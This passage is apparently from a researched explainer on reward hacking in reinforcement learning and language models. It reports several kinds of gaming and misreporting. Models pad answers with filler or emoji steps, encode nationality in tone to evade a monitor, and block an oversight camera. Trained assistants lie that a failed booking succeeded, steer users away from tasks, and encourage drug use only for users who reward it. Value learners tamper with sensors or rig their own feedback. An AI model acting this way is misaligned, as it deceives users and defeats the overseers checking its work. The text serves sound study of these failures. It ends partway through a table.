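Language models that solve maths problems face a similar difficulty when they are trained with a reward for each step. A reward for the right answer arrives only at the end, which makes it hard to tell which steps helped. A *process reward model* scores every step, and using these scores as *process rewards* can speed up learning.

The scores are often estimates of future success. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) labelled a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. They trained a process reward model on these labels and added its scores to the reward for a right answer.

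The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, some of them a single word or an emoji. Even a step containing little more than the word "nothing" scored 0.13. Since no score was below 0, every extra step added to the total. In the paper's main experiments, a right answer added 5 points and each step added up to 1, so six high-scoring filler steps added more than solving the problem did.

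The paper tests two fixes. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

reward for step k = min(score of step k − η, 0)

With η = 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.3 gets −0.5. The model still loses reward for a bad step, but it can't gain any by adding good ones.

*Delta* gives each step a reward equal to its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last gets no process reward. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, they receive 0.2, −0.1 and 0.8. The process rewards from each of these steps onwards then add up to that step's own score. Training therefore credits each step with its own score and the reward for the final answer, but not with the scores of later steps.

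The table shows what percentage of MATH, a set of competition problems, the model solved when it always chose the most probable next token.

| Reward used in training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.9 |
| Right answer only | 30.6 |
| Right answer + process rewards | 11.2 |
| Right answer + Clip | 30.3 |
| Right answer + Delta | 30.7 |
| Right answer + Clip and Delta | 31.4 |

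The result for unmodified process rewards comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell later. Clip and Delta prevent the damage, but together they add less than a point to the model's accuracy with the right-answer reward alone. For the strongest model in the study, a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was about 0.2 points.

Simpler corrections were less reliable. Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with repeated or meaningless steps. Penalizing each step or dividing the reward by the number of steps could still give some padded solutions more reward than the originals.

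### Judging a solution by its worst step

A single mistake can ruin a proof, however good the other steps are, so Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, score a solution by its lowest process reward instead of the sum. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w receives that score as its return (the total credited to it in training). Later steps receive 0 because they can't change the minimum.

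Suppose a model writes two planning steps that each score 0.8, then makes a mistake that scores −0.5 and continues with a step that scores −0.2.

| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First planning step | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Second planning step | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Mistake | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Continuation | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

If we ignore the baseline that training normally subtracts, rewarding the sum of the scores encourages planning and discourages attempts to solve the problem, while rewarding the minimum discourages everything that led to the mistake. Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by multiplying each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), with a small T, so that almost all the weight goes to the lowest score.

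The process reward model learned from human judgements of individual reasoning steps. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with the sum of the step rewards, it collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. Adding *verifiable rewards*, which check the final answer against a known solution, for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. When the minimum step reward was used instead of the sum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps.

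Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking:

- The model only plans and never solves the problem. The sum encourages this when planning steps get high scores.
- The model puts everything into one enormous step. This happened when they compared each step's reward with the average reward per step in other answers, which penalised solutions with more steps.
- The model writes "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right and gives such a step a high score because it can't tell that no solution will follow.

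Taking the minimum addresses only the first kind of reward hacking. A different baseline fixed the second. The third appeared at around training step 270 even with the minimum, and it occurred in every experiment that used only process rewards. Taking the minimum doesn't penalize a polite message with no mistakes, because none of its steps is bad.

Verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems helped much more when combined with the minimum. Training remained stable, and average accuracy reached 53.3%, compared with 48.3% when every problem had verifiable rewards. The paper reports an average of 49.3% for the minimum alone, but the five results it lists average 48.3%. Nearly all of the improvement over the minimum alone came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. Two of the other four results fell slightly. The combination also had the highest average for two other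 base models. These figures are for the best version of each model saved during training, so a later collapse would not lower them.

The extra checks did not fully protect training either. Another run used the same mixture but doubled the process rewards, and training collapsed at step 365, soon after long, repetitive answers began to pass the answer check.

The minimum is appropriate for a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the previous ones. It works poorly when the steps are independent, because one low score makes the others irrelevant. Designers have since tried other combinations. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists methods that mix process and outcome rewards, and others, such as ARCO, in which the criteria for each step develop along with the policy.

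### Paying for changes in value

A designer can also reward progress and charge the agent the same amount when it undoes that progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, call this potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which says how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward of

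F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over N steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. Without discounting, the rewards around a loop back to the starting state therefore sum to zero. If the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal, riding from 100 metres away to 60 earns a reward of 40, and riding back earns −40. With discounting, the total for a single loop may be positive or negative, but over an endless run the total approaches −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, as long as the potential is bounded.

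In the party example, we can use the value of each state as its potential. A robot that prepares forever then receives −1 + 18.63 − 18.63 = −1 a day, which is its true reward.

Shaping with a potential leaves the best policies unchanged, even if the potential is completely wrong. In the long run, it only subtracts the potential of the state the agent is already in, which its next action can't change. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of bonus for transitions may change which policy is best. The guarantee for shaping doesn't cover Delta. With Delta, the total from each step onwards still includes that step's own score, so an inflated score can make a worse step look best.

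A good potential can make learning much faster. If Φ is the true value function, the best action gives the highest reward on the next step, so the agent doesn't need to look further ahead. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as adding the potential to the initial value estimates. A potential therefore works like an initial guess that experience can correct.

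An exception arises when a task ends after a fixed time. Suppose the robot starts the week with an empty fridge, and its potential is 10 for each dinner stored there. Buying five dinners earns 50. Cooking each one then earns 10 in true reward and loses 10 in potential, so the total for the week is 50. But the robot also finishes with 50 if it leaves the food in the fridge until the week ends. Forbes and colleagues describe a fix by Marek Grześ that sets the potential to zero at the end. A robot that never cooks then loses the 50 points it earned for shopping and finishes with 0.

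Shaping can't correct an error in the reward it is added to. If the reward model gives 5 points too many for parsley, a robot's highest-scoring policy may be to serve undercooked rice with parsley, and that policy will still score highest after shaping. A good potential may just help the robot learn it sooner.

The guarantee also depends on the rewards being exact differences. Marklund and colleagues discuss work by Brad Knox and colleagues on rewards equal to the *advantage*, which is how much better or worse an action is than the best one available. The best action then earns 0 and every other action earns less, so an agent gains nothing by going round in circles. But when Knox and colleagues used a learned approximation of the advantage as the reward, their agents performed poorly.

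### Value functions that inflate themselves

The value estimates in the party example were correct, and only the way the robot received them was wrong. Some learning methods also make the estimates too high. *Q-learning* is a classic method that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It repeatedly moves this estimate towards

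r + γ × (the highest estimate of any action in the next situation)

Suppose the next situation offers ten actions, all truly worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages about 1.54. This is the optimizer's curse again, but here the overestimate becomes part of the data for the next estimate. The action that led to this situation then looks valuable too, and its overestimate is passed back in turn.

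If every situation has ten such actions and the noise never averages out, the overestimates settle at a level m where m = γ(m + 1.54). This gives m ≈ 14 at γ = 0.9 and m ≈ 152 at γ = 0.99, although every action's true value is zero. The calculation is pessimistic because real noise usually shrinks with experience, but the inflation can be worst where the agent has little experience.

Hado van Hasselt proposed *double Q-learning* in 2010. It keeps two sets of estimates, using one to choose the action that looks best and the other to estimate that action's value. If their errors are independent, the second set does not overrate the chosen action on average, so in the example the average falls from 1.54 to 0. When the actions differ in value, the result can be slightly too low because the first set sometimes chooses the wrong action. The method helps less if both sets make the same errors, as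 with ensembles of reward models.

*Conservative Q-learning*, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, is for agents that learn only from a fixed set of recorded experience. Such an agent can't try an overrated action and find out that it is bad. The method lowers the value estimates of actions that look good but are rare in the records, and raises those of recorded actions. If Ana's robot learned only from videos of ordinary dinners, the method would stop the robot from assigning an enormous value to jellyfish salad, but might also make it underrate a good new dish.

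Both ideas are still in use. Many algorithms for robot control train two value functions and use the lower estimate, and conservative Q-learning remains a common baseline for learning from recorded data. They matter less for language models, because much of that training doesn't take a maximum over learned action values. Cheng and colleagues, for example, compared each answer with the average of other answers to the same prompt. An average doesn't favour overestimates as a maximum does, but the policy can still learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

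### Optimising one step at a time

An agent can use estimates of future value without adding them up across steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, an overseer gives an action an approval score, which estimates how much it will help with the rest of the task. The agent maximises the immediate reward plus this score, and training gives it no credit for later rewards.

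The party example shows why this avoids double counting. Suppose the overseer's approval of an action is the value of the state it leads to. For a robot that is preparing, moving on leads to a state worth 19.81 and staying leads to one worth 18.63, so a robot that considers only the next score holds the party. A robot that adds up the same scores over time prepares forever, because preparing earns 18.63 a day instead of an average of about 0.38.

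The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does. They tested the method in three settings.

In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made it easy to get a high reward for bad code. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that training had room to improve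 it.

In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. The data were artificial, and nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the text, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced its score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model made its decisions without relying on nationality and scored about as well as possible under that constraint.

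The penalty may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still encoded it in the tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned a point, and the camera was supposed to end the task after the first box. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. A MONA agent with accurate approval pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but it hacked again if it planned too far ahead.

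Approval has to be based on what the overseer expects to happen, not on what actually happens. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and measuring the result. The model that rewrote the applications learned to influence this copy through the tone of the text, and the hacking returned. Basing approval on a better forecaster's predictions could cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, without telling the overseer why.

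MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. If Ana approves of any dinner with parsley on it, a robot that looks only one step ahead will still add parsley.

The main drawback is that the agent can't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and only later considered it brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved of it. In early 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for existing systems, where they thought better monitoring would usually be enough. They intended it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

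The loss can be large if the overseer's estimates are wrong. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) constructs an environment for agents that look k steps ahead and are guided by a score for each action. The rewards always come at step k + 1, and the scores favour the wrong action. Such an agent earns nothing, while one that always chooses the right action repeatedly collects the maximum reward.

It is unclear how well MONA works when the approval is learned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in the grid with the camera. One model estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability of hacking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The table compares the best result with the original researchers' earlier results.

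| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned approval prevented hacking, but the agent rarely did the task. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The short training also makes the absence of hacking less reassuring, because an agent that has barely learned to push one box into the hole may not have had time to learn the hack that uses two.

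## What can an agent gain by influencing what its value model learns?

Suppose Ana's robot keeps learning what she wants while it cooks for her. If it asks on Sunday morning, she says she would like more home-made stews, but if it asks at nine on a Tuesday evening, she says toast is fine. Toast takes three minutes, so a robot that earns points for giving Ana what it believes she wants does better if it asks on Tuesday evening. The robot gains by choosing the evidence its value model learns from, rather than by exploiting an error in a finished model.

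### Judging a plan by later values

An agent that keeps a probability for each of several utility functions can evaluate a plan using the probabilities it has now or the ones it would have after carrying out the plan. The LessWrong essay *value learners and wireheading* explains the difference with a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich, either at home or at work. The drone can find out where the person is at a small loss of utility. If it uses its current probabilities, which are equal for the two places, both destinations seem equally good, so checking seems pointless. Daniel Dewey's 2011 agent instead judges each possible future by the probabilities it would hold in that future. A drone that does this expects to deliver correctly every time if it checks and half the time if it doesn't, so it checks.

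Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes this rule as a formula. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(w | e, a) × Σ u(w) × P(u is correct | w)

where the first sum runs over possible worlds w, the second over utility functions u, and e is the evidence so far. A world includes whatever people tell the agent in it.

The paper's example is called "Cake or Death", after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it should value cakes and a 50% chance that it should value deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake half the time and cause three deaths the other half. Judged by its current values, these outcomes are worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5,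 so the agent doesn't ask. With the formula above, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

### Avoiding an unwelcome answer

The formula fails in a different way if the agent has already worked out that the programmers will say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 50–50 and causing three deaths is still worth 1.5. So it causes three deaths, although it knows what the programmers would have told it. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 rather than 1.5, and the agent would give up as much as 1.5 points to have the programmers confirm what it already knows.

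Armstrong calls this *motivated value selection*. The agent can predict the answer but doesn't learn anything from its own prediction. Ordinary Bayesian beliefs about facts can't behave like this. If an observation will come out as either o or not-o, then for any hypothesis h

P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not-o) × P(not-o) = P(h)

An agent's present probability for a hypothesis h equals the average of its possible later probabilities for h, so an agent that is certain it will come to believe h should believe it already. Armstrong proposes the same condition for values, "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct.

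An agent can meet this condition and still gain by avoiding a reliable source. Suppose it can make either three of the easy thing or one of the hard thing, and will learn whether cake or death is the easy one before it acts. It expects the source to say that the hard one is the right value. If it listens, it will make one of the hard thing, worth 1. If it doesn't, it will make three of the easy thing, worth 1.5 on average. So it avoids the source, even though cake and death each have an expected probability of 50% either way. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as "cakes are easy", but is unsure whether so strict a rule would be useful in practice.

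### Why an unconstrained value learner maximises its reward

Everitt and Hutter show how serious the problem becomes when the evidence about values is a reward signal. Their agent takes one action a, which leads to a state s. An evaluator sees s and sends a reward equal to the true utility of s. The agent receives a reward r, which differs from the one sent if the agent has tampered with its sensor.

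The agent starts with a probability C(u) for each utility function u, and it takes r to be the true utility of s. It also has a probability B(s | a) that an action leads to a state, and a probability B(r | s) that it will receive a given reward there. The value of an action is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

summed over all states, rewards and utility functions. This looks like an agent that cares about the state of the world and uses rewards only as evidence. The proof that it isn't takes four steps.

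1. When the agent receives r in state s, it rules out every utility function that gives s a value other than r.
2. It rescales the probabilities of the remaining functions so that they add up to 1.
3. All the remaining functions give s the value r, so the posterior expectation of utility is Σ C(u | s, r) × u(s) = r × 1 = r.
4. Substituting this into the formula gives V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r, which is the expected reward.

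The formula no longer contains the utility functions, so an agent that tries to learn what its evaluator wants chooses the same action as one that just maximizes reward. The agent's initial beliefs about values don't affect its choice, as long as at least one utility function is compatible with the reward it receives. The agent will fix its sensor at the highest reading if it can.

The exact equality depends on the assumption that r measures utility perfectly, but the incentive doesn't. Suppose the agent allowed for random noise with the same variance as true utility, both normally distributed around 0. The posterior expectation would then be r/2, and a higher reading would still raise it. The agent in the proof calculates its expectation correctly, but its beliefs leave out its own interference. The incentive would disappear only if those beliefs took the tampering into account, so that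 a reading of 1 from a sensor stuck at 1 wouldn't change its estimate of utility. Everitt and Hutter think this would probably solve the problem, but they fear it is too hard for designers to specify how each state of the world distorts the reward, especially when the agent represents those states in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

### Losing at chess on purpose

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the result with a chess program that can either reach a neutral position or lose. The program assigns a probability of 2/3 to the true utility function, which values a loss at −1, and 1/3 to another, which values a loss at 1. Both value a neutral position at 0.

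| Action | Value the agent calculates | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a neutral position | 0 | 0 |
| Lose with a working sensor | −1/3 | −1 |
| Lose with the sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | −1 |

With a working sensor, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent would rather not lose. With the sensor fixed at 1, it knows that it will receive a reward of 1 after the loss. Only the false utility function gives a loss that value, so its posterior probability becomes

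(1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1

The agent therefore loses the game and ends up certain that losing was the goal. It can't get the same result from a neutral position, because neither utility function gives that position a value of 1, so a reading of 1 would contradict both. The false evidence has to fit at least one utility function, so a larger pool would probably give the agent more ways to cheat.

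The problem can be detected before the agent acts, because the agent is certain that the fixed sensor will read 1 after a loss but gives only a 1/3 probability to a loss being worth 1. It therefore expects to give the false function probability 1 after this action, up from 1/3 now, which violates conservation of expected ethics. Everitt and Hutter base their remedy on forbidding actions that create such a mismatch.

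The same risk exists if the agent learns from what people do or recommend instead of from rewards. For example, an agent that infers Ana's preferences from her shopping could hide the stewing beef at the back of the freezer and then observe that she never uses it. *value learners and wireheading* suggests testing any such design by calculating whether the agent would raise its expected utility by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. If it would, the design has this problem, even if the agent's only job is to identify handwritten nines.

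### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines which kinds of value learning an agent can manipulate, using the example of a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer. A banker's rewards are easier to get, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1.

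A learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h), where h is the full history of what the agent did and observed. The average reward function after that history is Σ P(R | h) × R. The process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the expected value of this average, and *unriggable* otherwise. It is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, so the agent can discover it but can't change it.

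The child's way of learning can be any of these, depending on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the mother | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
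| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals an answer that was already settled. If the child knows that the mother favours banking and the father medicine, it chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. If the parents' answers are independent, the child can't steer towards banking because it doesn't know who would recommend it. But the parents would still disagree half the time, and then the choice of parent decides the career.

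Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove as a partial converse that any unriggable process has the same average reward function after every history as some uninfluenceable one. The uninfluenceable process may be strange, though. In the example of the parents with independent answers, its correct reward function when both would recommend banking is 1.5 times the banker's minus half the doctor's.

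An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can arrange to receive the other side's reward function while playing its own side. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of being used, so the process is unriggable. But the program now gets its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. As in Armstrong's example with cakes and deaths, the overall probabilities stay the same, but the probabilities given a particular fact, here the result of the toss, reverse.

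### Accepting less under every reward function

Suppose the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, and asking the mother costs 1 point under both reward functions.

| Action | Banker reward function | Doctor reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher in both columns, so a child who wanted to do well by either standard would ask him. But the agent is scored by the banker column if it asks the mother and by the doctor column if it asks the father. Asking the mother therefore scores 9 and asking the father scores 1, so the agent asks the mother.

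Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable learning process never does this. For any riggable process, the reward functions it can learn can be replaced with others that make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Whether a particular riggable agent does so therefore depends on the specific rewards its reward functions assign.

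These numbers can be partly arbitrary. Comparing 9 with 1 assumes that a banker's points and a doctor's points are on the same scale, and human comparisons don't set a zero point. If we added 20 to every reward under the doctor reward function, it would rank outcomes in the same order, but the agent would now compare 9 with 21 and ask the father. Designers might not notice that they had made this choice, since each reward function looks reasonable by itself.

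The agent is acting correctly by its own standard. We can replace its changing reward function with a single fixed one, which gives each complete history h the score Σ P(R | h) × R(h). Under this fixed function, having "asked the mother and heard banker" in the history simply raises the score. *value learners and wireheading* makes the same point about Dewey's formula. If the rule for changing utility functions depends only on the history, the agent in effect has one utility function over histories, which may reward things the designers didn't intend.

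### What the agents did in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas by training agents in a grid of 12 squares. The agent can collect money, which gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, or a stethoscope, which gives a reward of 1 under the doctor reward function. Every turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent asks a parent by stepping onto the parent's square, and the father is closer than the mother. If it asks neither parent, it keeps weighting the two reward functions 50–50.

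The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared the ordinary learner with an agent rewarded according to what the mother would say if asked, whether or not it asked her.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Reward it expects | True reward | True reward of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
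| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, banker or doctor equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother says banker and the father says doctor, the ordinary learner spends five turns on a question whose answer it can already predict, because its learning rule counts only answers it has actually heard. The comparison agent goes directly to the money without asking.

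Suppose both parents would say "doctor". If the agent asks, it will be left with a reward function that gives it at most 1. If it doesn't ask, it keeps the 50% weight on the banker function and expects a reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. But the true reward function is the doctor one, so the money is worth nothing and the agent's true reward is −0.1.

When all four combinations are equally likely, the agent can't steer towards either career, so it asks the father, who is closer. It expects to earn (9.7 + 0.7)/2 = 5.2. But in half of the cases the mother disagrees, and following the father's advice then earns −0.3 by her standard, so the true average is (5.2 − 0.3)/2 = 2.45. Ana's robot would do something similar if it asked Ben about dinner only because he was in the kitchen.

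### Why more data doesn't cure it

More comparisons can make a reward model more accurate, at least where its errors are independent. But more data wouldn't have helped in the first two rows of the table, because the agent already knew exactly what both parents would say. In the first row, it also predicted its reward correctly and still wasted 0.4 points.

More data can also make an agent more confident in a false conclusion if the agent chooses how to collect it. Suppose that, when asked what she wants to eat, Ana says stew 80% of the time on Sundays and 10% of the time on Tuesday evenings, and the Sunday answers are the ones she would stand by. Even if all her answers are sincere, a robot that asks only on Tuesday evenings will estimate after a thousand answers that she wants stew about 10% of the time, with a typical error of one percentage point.

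Armstrong lists ways an advanced agent could deliberately influence what its value model learns. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, phrase questions ambiguously or lead people towards the answer it wants. It could also be selective about its examples. For instance, people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train towards one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that learns by generalising could present whichever case leads to the more convenient generalisation. More extreme versions are bribing people, threatening them or taking over the communication channel.

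Everitt and Hutter point out that a utility function that equals the observed reward is consistent with every reward the agent could receive, whether or not the agent has tampered with the sensor. If the agent gives this function any weight at the start, no reward it receives can rule it out.

A correct model of how the answers came about would help. A robot that knew Ana's Tuesday answers mostly reflect tiredness would learn little about stew from them, and would gain nothing by asking on Tuesdays. The argument for maximising a posterior mean doesn't protect a riggable learner, because it assumes that the agent's probabilities are correct for every action it might take, including actions that change what it hears.

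### Frozen and retrained reward models

How much of this applies to language models depends on when the reward model learns. In the simplest arrangement, engineers train a reward model, freeze it, and then train the policy against it. The policy can exploit the reward model's errors but can't influence what it learns.

Freezing the value model leaves its errors in place. One reason to keep people involved during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, is that they can correct the reward model when the agent finds an exploit. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers therefore have to weigh how much retraining can reduce gaming against the opportunity it gives the agent to influence what the model learns.

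Retraining a reward model doesn't automatically reward an agent for influencing it. Suppose a model's flattering answers in January affect the reward model that engineers fit in February. If training credits each January answer only with its January score, it doesn't reinforce an answer for raising the scores that February's reward model gives. Flattery could still spread gradually, because flattering answers that win comparisons also train the next reward model to score flattery more highly. But ordinary training wouldn't favour a model that planned this. Everitt and Hutter's agents differ because they predict what they will come to believe and choose their actions accordingly.

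The incentive is much more direct if the feedback comes from the person the model has just been talking to, because the influence and the reward then occur in the same conversation and ordinary training connects them. Something similar could happen when a model evaluates its own work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) warns that models could gain control over their reward signals as they take on more of their own evaluation.

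### Models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effect of training a language model on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was already safety-trained. In each round, they ran conversations between the model and simulated users, used other language models to generate the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained the model on the results. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

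In one scenario, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether New York was a good idea in this weather. Talking the user out of the trip is very close to rigging, because a user who no longer wants to travel can't be disappointed by a failed booking.

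The researchers then used another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from them, which is harder to detect.

The model also learned to behave harmfully only with the users who would reward it. In a scenario resembling therapy, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no difference from the original model. Adding safety data improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

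The users were simulated, and the researchers chose scenarios where they expected trouble, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen with real people. The conversations were only one or two turns long. Exploratory runs with up to ten turns produced no significant increase in harm, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer and can't tailor the answer to that person.

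Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, turns real users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this process and report two kinds of reward hacking.

Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. This doesn't require a plan, because training made failed attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, the discarded invalid calls may have become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

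Composer also learned to ask too many clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Like the agent in the grid, which refused to ask a question, Composer avoided evidence that would have lowered its reward. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less, and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users also make reward hacking less likely to succeed, because people trying to finish their work notice when the model doesn't help. In a trial of Composer 1.5, users kept its edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. A model probably can't influence whether code stays in a project as easily as it can influence a thumbs-up, so this kind of feedback may be safer than the ratings Williams and colleagues simulated.

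OpenAI's experience with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o suggests that users don't always notice. OpenAI trained that version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it also uses, among other measures, in small trials before a release. A model that had learned to win users' approval would tend to do well in such a trial for the same reason it did well in training. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should penalise flattery that people come to regret, but it could also reward a model for making lasting changes to what satisfies them. Some of the research that Williams and colleagues cite suggests that manipulation would be worst when training optimises over long periods.

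## Which recorded cases of reward gaming fit these mechanisms?

Many of the best-known examples of reward gaming involve no learned value model. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes several from a list of about 60 that they compiled at DeepMind, including a boat that never finished its race. Newer cases mostly involve language models that write and run code. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes some that the nonprofit found while testing AI models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies how cheating passes from one agent to another, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported an outbreak of such cheating at Google DeepMind.

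The table sorts the main cases by what failed.

| What failed | Case | Reward | Behaviour | Mechanism | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | Simulated hand | Reward model trained on people's judgements of video clips | Hovered between the camera and the object | People mistook this for a grasp, and the reward model learned their mistake | Krakovna and colleagues |
| Learned score | Summaries | Combined score of several reward models | Doubled in length and copied more of the original | Every reward model overrated these habits | Eisenstein and colleagues |
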